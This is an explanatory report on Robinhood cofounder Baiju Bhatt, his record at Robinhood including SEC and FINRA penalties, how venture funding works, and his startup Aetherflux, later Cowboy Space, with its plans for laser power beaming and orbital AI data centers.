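# Baiju Bhatt, Cowboy Space and the investors behind its orbital data centers

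## What Cowboy Space plans and how startups like it are funded

Cowboy Space is a startup in San Carlos, California, that plans to put AI data centers into orbit and build the rocket to carry them. Baiju Bhatt, a cofounder of the stock-trading app Robinhood, founded the company as Aetherflux in 2024 and is its chief executive. As of early December 2026, it has one test satellite in orbit but no data center, and its rocket has not flown. The company tested an engine's combustion chamber in October and is aiming for a first flight in 2028, according to *Cowboy Space Reveals Big Iron Data Center Rocket* (Woodburn, 2026).

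### Why anyone would put AI chips in orbit

An orbital data center is a satellite that carries AI chips and powers them with sunlight. A customer on Earth would send up a question or a batch of data, the chips would process it, and the satellite would send the answer back by radio or laser link. Cowboy Space wants each of its satellites to run on about one megawatt. That is a lot of power for a spacecraft, but a one-megawatt data center on the ground is fairly modest, according to Data Center Frontier's *Cowboy Space and the Case for Orbital AI Data Centers*. The company therefore plans a constellation of up to 20,000 satellites, called Stampede.

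The appeal of orbital data centers is solar power, and how much a satellite can collect depends on its orbit. In low Earth orbit, from a few hundred to about 2,000 kilometers up, a satellite circles the Earth in an hour and a half to two hours. On many paths it spends up to a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. A dawn-dusk orbit avoids nearly all of that shadow because it passes close to both poles and follows the line between day and night, which keeps the Sun always to one side.

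If the Earth were a perfect sphere, a satellite could not stay above the day-night line. The plane of its orbit would stay fixed against the stars while the Earth moved around the Sun, and within three months the satellite would pass through the Earth's shadow on every orbit. But the Earth bulges at the equator, and the bulge's extra pull slowly turns the plane of the orbit. Engineers choose the orbit's height and tilt so that the plane turns just under one degree a day, or one full turn a year, which keeps pace with the Sun. These orbits are called "sun-synchronous", and the dawn-dusk orbit is the one that follows the day-night line. *Cowboy Space wants 20,000 satellites for Stampede* (Forrester, 2026) reports that the company has asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite systems, for sun-synchronous orbits between 700 and 1,000 kilometers. Even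 there, a satellite passes through shadow for some minutes of each orbit during part of the year.

A solar panel in such an orbit yields roughly three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study from Forethought, a research group that works on the consequences of advanced AI. A rough calculation gives a ratio of about four and a half. Above the atmosphere, each square meter facing the sun receives about 1,360 watts almost continuously. In a sunny desert, a square meter of panel may get 1,000 watts at noon, but nights, low sun and clouds reduce the round-the-clock average to about 300. The panel in orbit also needs far less battery storage because it is almost always in sunlight.

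The other half of the case for orbit is the wait for grid power on the ground. A large data center normally needs a grid connection, and utilities in many places have more applicants than they can serve. The largest AI sites can wait years, according to Data Center Frontier, and Forethought also describes queues of several years. Forethought doubts that the grid is a hard limit, however. Developers already get around it by installing gas turbines on site, and although turbine makers have long backlogs, they can expand. The wait is therefore a reason to consider orbit, but it doesn't make orbit necessary. Satellite operators also face their own requirements, since they have to apply for a license and secure a place on a rocket.

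### What gets harder

Everything in an orbital data center has to be launched by rocket, including the solar panels and cooling equipment, whose weight matters little to an operator on the ground. Forethought puts the current price of launch at roughly $1,500 a kilogram. Cowboy Space therefore wants the rocket's upper stage, the part that carries the payload the last stretch to orbit, to stay there and serve as the body of the satellite, since the company would be launching that metal anyway.

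Heat is a problem for orbital data centers because a vacuum is an excellent insulator, which is why thermos flasks have one in their walls. People tend to get this backward. Forrester's account of the license application describes the satellites as drawing on the "freezing cold of space" to keep their electronics cool, which makes it sound as though space does the cooling. On Earth, air or water carries heat away from hot equipment, but in orbit there is no surrounding air or water to do this. Practically all the power that goes into the chips turns into heat, and a satellite can only lose that heat steadily by radiating it as infrared light from a large surface called a radiator.

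How large follows from a standard formula, the Stefan-Boltzmann law. A surface of area A at absolute temperature T radiates a power

P = εσAT⁴

where σ is a constant of nature (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power) and ε, between 0 and 1, measures how well the surface emits. Take a flat panel with an ε of 0.9 that radiates from both faces. At 27°C it sheds about 830 watts per square meter, so one megawatt needs some 1,200 square meters, nearly three basketball courts. At 60°C the figure drops to about 800 square meters, because the fourth power rewards even a modest rise in temperature. A real radiator would need more, since it also absorbs some warmth from the Sun and the Earth. Engineers would therefore like to run it hot, but heat flows only from warmer to cooler, so a hotter radiator means hotter chips.

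Data Center Frontier, a trade publication whose writer used an OpenAI model for parts of the article, treats cooling as one of the main constraints on the design. Forethought considers cooling more manageable than its reputation suggests, given light carbon-fiber panels with special coatings. The physics clearly allows such a radiator, but Forethought concedes that nobody has deployed one with that performance at the size required.

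In orbit, "radiation" also refers to fast charged particles from the Sun and deep space. The atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field keep most of them away from computers on the ground. One particle can flip a bit in memory and corrupt a calculation. It can also cause a latch-up, a kind of short circuit that may destroy the chip unless something cuts the power quickly. Years of exposure also wear components down. Radiation-hardened processors exist, but they lag well behind the best AI chips, so an operator has to choose between fast chips that fail more often and hardened ones that may be too slow to be worth launching.

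Technicians also can't go up to make repairs. In ordinary data centers they regularly replace failed chips, but when a chip fails in orbit, its share of the solar panel and radiator is wasted too. Forethought assumes in its model that a satellite loses 9% of its computing capacity each year, which would leave about 62% after five years. It acknowledges that the true rate could be higher or lower.

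Partly for this reason, Forethought and Data Center Frontier expect early orbital data centers to do inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer requests. If one answer fails, the operator can try again. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up the rest.

### How venture capital works

A company that expects its first rocket flight in 2028 can hardly pay its engineers out of sales, and a bank would be unlikely to lend it much. A lender earns only interest if the business succeeds but may lose the whole loan if it fails, so lenders look for steady income or property they can seize. Startups instead raise money by selling shares, usually to venture capital firms.

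A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families commit money to a fund that typically runs for about ten years. The firm's partners pick the companies, charge the fund a yearly fee (2% is common) and keep a share of any profit, often a fifth. The fund usually gets its money back only when a company lists on a stock exchange or somebody buys it, and until then the company's shares are hard to sell.

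Startups raise this money in rounds. Seed money comes first and pays for a small team and perhaps a prototype. It often comes from individuals or small funds, and founders sometimes put in their own. Series A is the first large round in which outside investors buy shares, Series B is the second, and so on. The letters mark the order of the rounds but are a poor guide to their size. Aetherflux raised $50 million in its Series A, announced in April 2025 while the company was preparing to test laser power transmission from orbit (Reim, 2025, *Aetherflux Raises $50m, Eyes 2026 Laser Power Beaming Demo*). Its Series B raised $275 million 13 months later.

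Each round normally has a lead investor, who negotiates the price with the founders, examines the business most closely, usually invests the most and often takes a board seat. The other investors mostly accept the lead's terms. Index Ventures, a firm with offices in London and San Francisco, led both of these rounds, according to SpaceNews' *Cowboy raises $275 million to build rockets*. Bhatt told SpaceNews that the company had raised around $365 million in total, so about $40 million must have come from outside the two rounds.

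The price of a funding round is generally quoted as a valuation of the whole company, inferred from the price of the new shares. If an investor pays $20 million for newly issued shares that amount to a fifth of the company, the post-money valuation, which includes the new cash, is $100 million. The pre-money valuation, which excludes it, is $80 million. Cowboy Space received $275 million in its Series B, and in its May 2026 announcement it gave a "$2B valuation" without specifying which kind. The Series B investors bought 13.75% of the company if the figure is post-money, as such figures usually are, or about 12% if it is pre-money.

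Investors will pay that for a rocket that has never flown because of how venture funds make their returns. An investor who buys shares for $10 million can lose at most $10 million, but the possible gain has no limit. Imagine a $200 million fund that puts $10 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve fail outright, and seven return $20 million each, for a total of $140 million, which would leave the fund with a loss. But if the twentieth company returns fifty times the investment, it brings in $500 million, and the fund more than triples its money. Venture capital returns tend to be concentrated in this way, so partners spend less effort on avoiding failures than on making sure they own a share of the rare enormous success.

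The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how likely success must be to justify investing in Cowboy Space. Suppose the company would be worth $40 billion if its plan worked and nothing if it didn't. Someone who invested at a $2 billion valuation would get back twenty times the stake on success, so a one-in-twenty chance would be enough to break even on average. The real threshold is higher, because later funding rounds will shrink the investor's percentage and because money locked up for a decade ought to earn something. But it may still be far below one half, so a venture firm can rationally fund a plan it thinks will probably fail.

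The $2 billion figure is also a negotiated price, not a market value. The founders and a handful of investors agree on the price of a private round, perhaps once a year. Thousands of people trade a listed company's shares every day, and those who think the price is too high can sell or bet on a fall. Investors who think a private company is worth half the negotiated price stay away, so their opinion doesn't affect it.

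Investors in these rounds also usually get preferred stock, which entitles them to take their money back before the founders and employees receive anything. Cowboy Space has not published its terms, but suppose the Series B carries the ordinary version of this right and somebody later buys the whole company for $500 million. The Series B investors could claim their full $275 million, while a 13.75% stake without that right would bring about $69 million. A valuation applies the price of these protected shares to every share in the company, including those without the protection, so it tends to overstate what the whole company would sell for.

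### Timeline, 2013 to December 2026

- 2013: Bhatt and Vlad Tenev found Robinhood.
- 2024: Bhatt leaves his post at Robinhood and starts Aetherflux, which plans to collect solar power in orbit and beam it to the ground by infrared laser.
- April 2025: Aetherflux announces its $50 million Series A.
- May 11, 2026: The company takes the name Cowboy Space and announces its Series B along with its plan for orbital data centers.
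- May 14, 2026: It applies to the FCC for permission to operate Stampede.
- September 2026: News emerges that it has leased a factory of about 291,000 square feet in Kent, near Seattle, to build its spacecraft, as Boyle (2026), in *Cowboy Space leases a huge facility in the Seattle area*, reported.
- October 1, 2026: Its first satellite, Reason-1, reaches orbit on a SpaceX rocket to test power beaming.
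- October 26, 2026: It unveils its own rocket, Big Iron. Wall (2026), in *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers*, gives the target for the first flight as late 2028.
- November 2026: The FCC clears a much larger rival, SpaceX's plan for a million data center satellites, according to the Associated Press' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026).
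- Early December 2026: The FCC does not appear to have ruled on Stampede, and neither the company nor the press seems to have reported a result from Reason-1's laser test.

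## Baiju Bhatt at Robinhood and his departure in 2024

Baiju Bhatt's father was a research scientist at NASA's Langley Research Center, and Bhatt has been interested in space since childhood, according to Upfront Summit's speaker biography, *Building Power & Compute in Space*. Bhatt earned a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in mathematics at Stanford University. He met Vlad Tenev, who was also studying mathematics there, on a summer research program. Tenev (2021) told Congress that he moved to America from Bulgaria at the age of five and that Bhatt is the son of immigrants.

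Before Robinhood, Bhatt started two finance companies in New York, according to *Baiju Bhatt*, his official Robinhood biography. He and Tenev incorporated Robinhood in November 2013. Bhatt later wrote, in a post that Banking Dive quoted, that the idea came out of Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protest movement against the power of big banks. In the early days, the founders walked around the Stanford campus, showing people their designs and asking what they thought.

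Bhatt and Tenev were co-chief executives and co-presidents until November 2020, when Tenev took over alone. Bhatt was chief creative officer from March 2021 to March 2024. These dates come from Robinhood's *Letter from Our Chair and Chief Executive Officer*, the proxy statement for the company's 2026 shareholder meeting, which lists no executive role for Bhatt in the four months between the two jobs, although he remained a director. Bhatt's farewell post says he was co-chief executive for "almost a decade", but the filings show seven years.

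### How Robinhood made money from free trades

Before Robinhood, brokers often charged $8 to $10 per trade, according to Robinhood's *Prospectus* for its 2021 stock market listing. Someone investing $100 would have lost nearly a tenth of it on the first purchase. Robinhood charged no commission and required no minimum balance.

Most of its revenue came instead from market makers, trading firms that buy and sell shares and earn the small gap between the two prices. For example, the highest price any buyer is offering for a share might be $10.00, and the lowest any seller will accept $10.02. When a customer places a buy order, Robinhood passes it to a market maker, which sells the share at or just below $10.02 and hopes to replace it for closer to $10.00. Market makers like small investors' orders because these investors rarely know anything about a company that other traders don't, so they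 pay the broker for sending the orders, a practice known as payment for order flow.

This gives the broker a conflict of interest. A market maker can use part of its two cents to give the customer a better price or to pay the broker, and the broker decides which market maker gets the order. If the customer pays half a cent more per share than at another broker, an order for ten shares costs an extra five cents, far less than an $8 commission. An order for 2,000 shares costs an extra $10, which is more than the commission.

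Payment for order flow and similar payments on cryptocurrency trades made up 81% of Robinhood's revenue in the first quarter of 2021. One market maker, Citadel Securities, supplied about 31% of revenue, according to Fortune's *Robinhood posts big gains and big risks in its IPO filing* (2021). The company therefore did well when its customers traded a lot, as they did in 2020. Revenue rose from $278 million in 2019 to $959 million in 2020, and funded accounts more than doubled to 12.5 million. By then the big established brokers had dropped their commissions too.

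### What the regulators found

In December 2020, a month after Bhatt stopped being co-chief executive, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, charged Robinhood's brokerage arm with misleading customers about order flow. The SEC (2020) found that between 2015 and late 2018 the company made misleading statements and omissions about its largest source of revenue, including on website pages that explained how it made money. From October 2018 to June 2019, the company also falsely claimed on its website that the quality of its trades matched or beat its competitors'.

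Customers were getting worse prices, largely because Robinhood took unusually high payments from market makers. The SEC estimated that customers lost a combined $34.1 million, even after counting what they saved on commissions. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its practices.

The second case was broader. In June 2021 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, fined the same subsidiary $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. It was the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. Robinhood had given millions of customers false or misleading information since 2016, including about how much cash they had and whether they could trade with borrowed money. One customer who believed he had switched borrowing off took his own life in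 June 2020 and left a note expressing confusion about the borrowing. Robinhood had also shown him an inaccurate negative cash balance.

FINRA also examined how Robinhood ran its systems. The company used software to decide which customers could trade options, which are contracts that can lose money much faster than shares, and the software often approved people based on inconsistent or illogical answers. On March 2 and 3, 2020, when the market was very volatile, the website and app went down and customers couldn't reach their accounts. Robinhood didn't use its emergency plan for keeping the business running because the plan only covered events at the company's physical premises. The company had failed to report tens of thousands of customer complaints. It neither admitted nor denied the charges.

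### The GameStop crisis and the stock market listing

Robinhood's worst crisis came in January 2021, while Bhatt had no executive post. Small investors, many of them organizing online, were bidding up shares of GameStop, a struggling video game retailer, and a few similar companies. Robinhood abruptly stopped its customers from buying more.

Robinhood said it paused purchases because it was short of collateral. American stock trades then took two business days to complete, and the clearinghouse between the two brokers required each to put up a deposit in case it failed before paying. The deposit grew with the volume of unfinished purchases and the swings in price, so a rush into a few volatile stocks could raise it enormously overnight. Robinhood had built its own system for clearing trades, so it had to find this money itself, and blocking new purchases held the deposit down.

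Many customers were unconvinced. Citadel Securities belongs to the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin. His fund is a separate business, but the connection looked bad for a company that promised to "democratize finance for all". Fortune's *Robinhood IPO filing reveals new info on the GameStop frenzy* (2021) recounted that a House committee questioned Tenev at hearings in February. By July, according to Fortune, Robinhood knew of about 50 proposed class actions over the restrictions.

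The company also raised emergency money that month by selling convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. One batch brought in $2.53 billion. Its buyers also received warrants, which entitled them to buy up to $379.8 million of shares at $26.60 each. When Robinhood listed that summer at $38, the warrants gave them a paper profit of about $160 million, on top of whatever they made on the notes. Robinhood reported a net loss of $1.4 billion for the first quarter of 2021, after a $1.5 billion charge for the rising value of the notes and warrants. The charge didn't use any cash, but the rescue left existing shareholders with a smaller share of the company, on terms that favored the buyers.

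Robinhood's shares began trading on July 29, 2021. The offering raised about $1.9 billion for the company, according to *Robinhood's IPO* (2021), a notice from Cravath, one of the law firms involved. At $38 a share, the company was worth about $32 billion. Bhatt and his related entities owned about 7.8%, worth about $2.5 billion on paper.

### How much carries over to rockets and satellites

Jan Hammer, a partner at Index Ventures and a friend of Bhatt's, wrote in *Delivering Energy to Planet Earth* that Bhatt "knows what it takes to build a complex, regulated company at scale". Hammer was well placed to know, since he was on Robinhood's board with Bhatt in June 2021 (Robinhood, 2021). But he was writing in 2025 to explain why Index had just invested in Aetherflux, Bhatt's next company.

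The part about scale and complexity is accurate. In seven years as co-chief executives, Bhatt and Tenev took Robinhood from nothing to nearly a billion dollars in annual revenue, built a clearing system and pushed the brokerage industry to drop its commissions. Robinhood says it has since grown to 27 million funded customers and $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025, though Tenev was sole chief executive during that period.

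The word "regulated" is harder to defend. Most of the conduct that the SEC and FINRA punished took place while Bhatt was co-chief executive. Neither regulator's announcement names him, and the filings don't show how the founders divided the work, so it would be unfair to blame him for any one failure. But as co-chief executive, he was responsible for the whole company. The prospectus also describes improvements, including sturdier systems, phone support and three times as many customer service staff, but it dates from July 2021, when Tenev was sole chief executive. Bhatt has certainly seen what happens when a company grows faster than its controls, but Robinhood's record doesn't show whether he learned to prevent it.

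In Hammer's favor, Robinhood survived all this. The two penalties and the customer repayments came to about $135 million, or 14% of its 2020 revenue, and the company went public within weeks of the second penalty. An investor could reasonably conclude that Robinhood could afford its mistakes.

Mistakes like Robinhood's may not be fixable in rocketry. Robinhood could update its app, and it could put right much of what it got wrong with money. Jessica Hopper, FINRA's head of enforcement, complained of a "willingness to 'break things' and fix them later". An engineer can't fix a rocket after it has exploded, and nobody can go up to repair a satellite, as discussed in the first section. The faults FINRA described were mostly in testing, backup plans and supervision, and neglecting these has serious consequences in spaceflight.

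The timing of regulation is different too. Robinhood needed approval to open as a broker, but after that it could operate for years before regulators penalized its conduct. The SEC's case, which ended in 2020, reached back to 2015. A launch company needs a government license before it flies, and after a serious accident it generally has to investigate before it can fly again. Bhatt's experience with agencies and lawyers should help with the applications, but less with the engineering evidence they require.

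Robinhood also learned quickly whether people wanted its product. More than 80% of its new accounts in 2020 came through word of mouth or its referral program, and revenue from a typical group of new customers covered the cost of attracting them in less than five months. Cowboy Space expects to spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars before it can sell computing from a satellite launched on its own rocket. Bhatt's physics degree presumably helps him follow the engineers' arguments, but he had never built a spacecraft, so the company depends heavily on the people he hires.

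Bhatt's ability to raise money and persuade people to join him does carry over. Several early investors in Robinhood also invested in Aetherflux. So did Tenev and Dan Gallagher, Robinhood's legal chief and a former SEC commissioner, according to Via Satellite's *Aetherflux Raises $50M Series A Round to Build Space Solar Power*. Gallagher's investment is interesting because few people know Robinhood's regulatory troubles better, though the size of his stake is not public and friendship may have played a part.

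*Here Come The Space Lasers* (2026), Core Memory's notes to a podcast interview with Bhatt, compares him to Elon Musk, who went from the payments company PayPal to founding the rocket company SpaceX. SpaceX's first three launches failed, and people remember Musk's move because the company later succeeded. His example shows that such a move can work, but one success picked out afterward is weak evidence of the next founder's odds.

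### Leaving in March 2024

Robinhood announced on March 21, 2024 that Bhatt would step down as chief creative officer "to pursue other entrepreneurial interests", in a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Robinhood Markets, Inc. Co-Founder Baiju Bhatt To Step Down* (2024). Bhatt gave up his executive role and was then paid as an outside director, according to Fintool's *Baiju Bhatt*. He had stopped running the company more than three years earlier. The 2026 proxy statement lists him as chief executive of Aetherflux from October 2023, five months before he left Robinhood, although the startup was not announced until October 2024.

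Bhatt kept his seat on the board. Shareholders re-elected him on June 2, 2026 to serve until the 2027 annual meeting, and he received more than 99% of the votes cast for or against him, according to Robinhood's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). There was little doubt about the result because the founders and their related entities hold all of Robinhood's Class B shares, which carry ten votes each and about 58% of the total voting power, and a voting agreement requires each founder to support the other's election.

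When the departure was announced, Bhatt said little about why he was going. In his post he mentioned a "next enterprise" and promised to say more soon. He gave his reasons that December on a podcast, described in Via Satellite's *Baiju Bhatt on Aetherflux's Vision to Build a Power Grid in Space* (2024). He said that his passion for space began with looking up to his father, and that the pace of innovation in the commercial space industry inspired him. That explains his choice of field better than the timing, and a founder promoting a new company has every reason to present it as a lifelong ambition.

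Bhatt could afford the $10 million he later put into Aetherflux. At Robinhood's 2021 listing he sold 1.25 million shares for $45.5 million before tax, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Baiju Bhatt* (2021), a copy of his disclosure to the SEC. He still owned about 8% of Robinhood when he left, according to a Forbes figure cited in FinTech Futures' *Robinhood co-founder Baiju Bhatt departs to "pursue other entrepreneurial interests"*.

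By April 2026 Bhatt and his family's trusts and companies held about 51.9 million Robinhood shares, or 5.8% of the company. He controlled 32% of the votes, but that figure overstates his financial stake because it reflects shares that carry ten votes each and includes about 9.2 million shares owned by entities related to Tenev. Bhatt votes those shares but has no financial interest in them. He has also been selling shares, including 57,261 that his trust sold on April 16 at prices starting around $84, under a trading plan adopted the previous November, according to OPI Insider (2026).

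At $84 a share, the 51.9 million shares were worth about $4.4 billion. Selling about a twelfth of them would have brought in roughly $365 million before tax, as much as Cowboy Space had raised in total by May 2026. Bhatt could therefore have largely funded the company's early years himself, but he took outside investors' money and shared the risk with them.

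## Aetherflux and the plan to beam solar power from orbit

Bhatt was Aetherflux's only investor until April 2025. He put in about $10 million and told SpaceNews in October 2024 that this would get the company through a first test in orbit. Most accounts date the company to 2024, but The American Bazaar put its founding in late 2023, which fits the October 2023 start date in Robinhood's proxy statement.

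Bhatt announced the company on October 9, 2024, when it had just under ten employees. He had been asking what new businesses would become possible once rockets such as SpaceX's Starship could carry heavy cargo cheaply, and he thought solar power would be one of the first. In his announcement, he said that "this isn't your grandfather's space solar power concept", as quoted in CleanTechnica's *The Crowded Field Of Space Solar Suddenly Got More Crowded-er* (2024).

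Aetherflux had 25 people by June 2025, Loizos (2025) reported in *The Robinhood founder who might just revolutionize energy, if he succeeds*. Some came from SpaceX, the electric-car maker Rivian and the self-driving car company Cruise, and others from Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory known for its giant lasers. Index Ventures also listed early Robinhood staff and people from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker Anduril and the US Navy.

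The company bought the body of its first satellite from Apex, a Los Angeles startup in which Bhatt was already an investor, according to Bloomberg's *Billionaire Backs Space-Laser Solar Startup After Robinhood Exit* (2024). Aetherflux would build the laser, the telescope and the ground station itself. In October 2024 it hoped to launch by early 2026, but by June 2025 the target had moved to June 2026.

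### Why the older design had to be enormous

Isaac Asimov wrote about collecting solar power in space in 1941, and NASA studied the idea in the 1970s. The design from that period was a satellite several kilometers wide in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometers above the equator. A satellite there stays above the same point on the ground and is in sunlight nearly all the time. It would send power down as microwaves, which pass through clouds almost unhindered. NASA shelved the plan after estimates reached $1 trillion in today's money, according to Undecided's *Why Space-Based Solar Isn’t Entirely Stupid*.

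The size follows from the way beams spread. Even a perfect beam widens as it travels, and it widens faster if the wavelength is long or the transmitter is small. The diameter of the spot on the ground is roughly

d = 2.44 × λ × L ÷ D

where λ is the wavelength, L is the distance and D is the width of the transmitter, known as its aperture. The factor of 2.44 measures the spot out to its first dark ring, which takes in about 84% of the energy.

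The older design used microwaves with a wavelength of about 12 centimeters. From 36,000 kilometers up, a transmitter one kilometer wide makes a spot about 10.5 kilometers across. A transmitter one meter wide would spread its beam over 10,500 kilometers, most of the width of the planet, and deliver practically nothing. Nobody could build a cheap version first and learn from it, which is why Bhatt told SpaceNews that the old design was "all or nothing".

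An infrared laser has a wavelength of about one micrometer, roughly 100,000 times shorter. The formula gives a spot about 12 meters wide for a laser 500 kilometers up with a 10-centimeter aperture. Aetherflux's figures were a 10-meter spot from 550 kilometers, which requires an aperture of about 13 centimeters. Bhatt later wanted five-meter spots, which would require a 27-centimeter aperture, the size of telescopes that many amateur astronomers own.

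Those figures are for a satellite directly overhead. At 30 degrees above the horizon, the satellite is about 990 kilometers away, and the 10-meter spot grows to 18 meters. Turbulence in the air widens the spot further.

### From sunlight to a laser and back

The satellite's solar panels charge its batteries, which power laser diodes, small chips that turn electricity into light. The light goes into an optical fiber that serves as the laser, and a telescope points the beam at the ground.

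The satellite finds its target by sending down a weak test signal, which the ground station bounces back. It uses the returning light to lock on, and only then powers the laser from its batteries. Solar cells on the ground turn the infrared light back into electricity. Once the satellite passes out of view, it tries to connect to another station, and the first station can take power from the next satellite. Bhatt described most of this sequence to Via Satellite in December 2024.

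Aiming the laser is difficult because, as Henri Barde, a retired head of power systems at the European Space Agency (ESA), told Undecided, it would have to point to within about one microradian, or about half a meter on the ground from 550 kilometers up. The satellite also moves at more than seven kilometers a second, so the ground station shifts by more than 25 meters relative to it in the time light takes to travel up from the station and back. The laser has to aim ahead by that distance, which is more than the width of the spot. Communication satellites already aim lasers this precisely, but with far weaker beams.

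A satellite that turns sunlight into electricity and then back into light can target a much smaller receiver than one that reflects sunlight with a flat mirror. The Sun is a disk about half a degree wide in the sky, so its rays reach the mirror from slightly different directions and spread out after they are reflected. From 550 kilometers up, the reflected patch would be about five kilometers wide, and a receiver the size of a tennis court would catch almost none of the light. A patch that wide could suit a large solar farm, and Reflect Orbital, another startup in which Bhatt invested, plans to reflect sunlight onto solar farms after dark.

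### How much power would reach the ground

Each conversion loses energy. Barde estimated that the laser would waste about half its electricity as heat and that the receiver would capture less than half of what was left, so the satellite would have to put about five kilowatts into the laser to deliver one. Good solar panels for spacecraft convert about 30% of sunlight. At 550 kilometers, a satellite also spends up to 35 minutes of each 96-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. For one square meter of panel, these figures give:

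| Stage | Share kept | Watts left |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight above the atmosphere | | 1,360 |
| Electricity from the panel | 30% | about 410 |
| Laser light | 50% | about 205 |
| Electricity on the ground | 40% | about 80 |
| Average over a whole orbit | 64% | about 50 |

An ordinary panel in a sunny desert turns about 20% of its light into electricity, so it yields about 60 watts per square meter from the round-the-clock average of 300 watts of sunlight given in the first section. On Barde's figures, a panel in orbit would deliver slightly less than that, even with no clouds, no battery losses and a receiver always in view. If the laser and the receiver were each 70% efficient, the panel in orbit would deliver about twice as much as the one in the desert. But panels for spacecraft cost 100 to 200 times as much per watt, according to Undecided, and launching them adds to the cost.

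According to ESA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Space Based Solar Power*, a microwave system needs to turn roughly 10% to 15% of the sunlight on its panels into power in the grid. Barde's figures for the laser work out at 6%.

Heat is also a problem for the satellite. A laser that draws five kilowatts and wastes half of it as heat needs a few square meters of radiator. In Freethink's *The billionaire building space lasers to power Earth*, Andrew Yarmola, Aetherflux's head of engineering, said that many parts had to stay within a narrow temperature range and that balancing heaters against radiators would be "a key challenge".

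The first satellite would be in view for about ten minutes per pass but would transmit for only 30 seconds to a minute, according to Payload's *Robinhood Cofounder Reveals New Space Solar Power Start-Up*. A one-kilowatt beam carries about 17 watt-hours in a minute, roughly one smartphone charge. The receiver would lose more than half of that, leaving enough for a test but far too little to run a base.

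A continuous supply would take many satellites. Payload reported a plan for 100, while Bloomberg wrote that there could eventually be thousands. Thousands seems more realistic. If a satellite has to be at least 30 degrees above the horizon to send a useful beam, it can serve only about 0.4% of the Earth's surface at any moment. With 100 satellites spread evenly, a given site would have none in range most of the time. Aetherflux could improve coverage by choosing orbits that favor its customers' latitudes, or customers could rely on batteries between passes.

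Clouds are a harder problem, because thick cloud would scatter Aetherflux's infrared laser and cut off the receiver. The company correctly advertised that weather doesn't affect sunlight in space, but its laser still had to pass through the weather to reach the ground. A company with many ground stations can send the power to a site with clear skies, but the customer under the cloud would still need large batteries or a generator and fuel.

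Bhatt also argued that small receivers would save the land that solar farms take up. Ordinary panels covering a circle 10 meters across in a desert would average nearly five kilowatts. At Barde's efficiency, a laser would have to shine about 12 kilowatts of light on the same circle, day and night, to match them. Such a beam would be roughly a tenth as intense as noon sunlight, but it could still injure people's eyes because they can't see infrared and wouldn't blink or look away. The company planned to shut the beam off automatically if anything interrupted the link, and it had two laser safety officers by October 2024.

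### The Pentagon as first customer

Aetherflux chose the US Department of Defense as its first customer because expensive power can still be worth buying where the alternative is worse. Remote military bases commonly run on diesel generators, and convoys may have to bring the fuel through hostile territory. The company also hoped to serve remote mines and disaster areas.

A 2007 study by the Pentagon's National Security Space Office suggested powering remote bases from orbit, but the government didn't act on its recommendations, SpaceNews noted. Bhatt, who was trying to win the Pentagon as a customer, said he was not familiar with the study.

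In February 2025 Aetherflux secured support for a project named AETHER from the Department of War's Operational Energy Capability Improvement Fund, according to Ahmad (2026) in *Aetherflux*, a profile for the Space Frontier Foundation. The money was to help the company show that it could send power down from low Earth orbit. The fund pays for early demonstrations of new energy technology. Congress began financing it in 2012, when supply lines in Afghanistan were under threat, as the department's *OECIF / OEPF* explains.

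Neither side disclosed the amount. The fund's budget line for 2025 was about $156 million, according to HigherGov's *Operational Energy Capability Improvement*. That money also covered nuclear reactors, aircraft and batteries, so Aetherflux's share was probably a small fraction. Research funding also doesn't commit the Pentagon to buying any power. It may have helped Aetherflux mainly by showing investors that a possible customer took the idea seriously.

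The military had been working on power beaming for years. In 2019 the Naval Research Laboratory sent 400 watts across 325 meters by laser, and in 2023 it began the first laser power-beaming experiment in space. *First In-Space Laser Power Beaming Experiment Surpasses 100 Days* (Hamisevicz, 2023) describes that experiment. In May 2025 Defense Department researchers sent 800 watts over eight kilometers on the ground. A beam coming straight down from orbit passes through about as much air as one that travels eight kilometers at sea level, so this result is more relevant than the distance suggests. But it doesn't test aiming from a fast-moving satellite, and a beam spreads much more over 550 kilometers.

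The military remained interested in power from orbit after Aetherflux turned to AI. Breaking Defense reported that in May 2026 the Air Force hired another startup, Overview Energy, for a year-long study of where such power could be useful. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Power Beaming (SPB)*, a Pentagon call for prototypes, set a July 2026 deadline for proposals. Bhatt seems to have been right that the Pentagon was interested, but it was still paying for studies and prototypes.

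### The argument over cost

In January 2024, nine months before Bhatt's announcement, NASA published a skeptical report on space solar power. Its author, Erica Rodgers, said the designs it examined were 12 to 80 times more expensive than renewable energy on the ground, according to Freethink. Supporters replied that NASA had used outdated assumptions and that launch prices would keep falling.

Bhatt told SpaceNews that the report was informative but dealt with "very large scale" systems, so it had little on how to get started. He had a point, since NASA's figures don't apply directly to small satellites with lasers. But small satellites mainly reduce the cost of the first experiment, not necessarily the cost of each unit of power. SpaceNews reported no cost estimate from Bhatt to compare with NASA's. His plan was easier to defend for military bases, where power can cost far more than on the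 grid, than for his longer-term aim of competing with ordinary power stations.

Barde had asked in a May 2024 column whether space solar power had finally found its moment, and answered "almost certainly no". IEEE Spectrum's *Space-based Solar Power*, which introduced his case, warned that such projects would take money away from less risky improvements to batteries, hydrogen and the grid. In Bloomberg, Bhatt answered the skeptics by saying that the technology was still theoretical and that comparisons would mean more once his company had made it real. That argument is reasonable for a $10 million test but weaker for a whole constellation, because a test could show that the laser works without reducing the cost of the panels or solving the problem of cloud cover.

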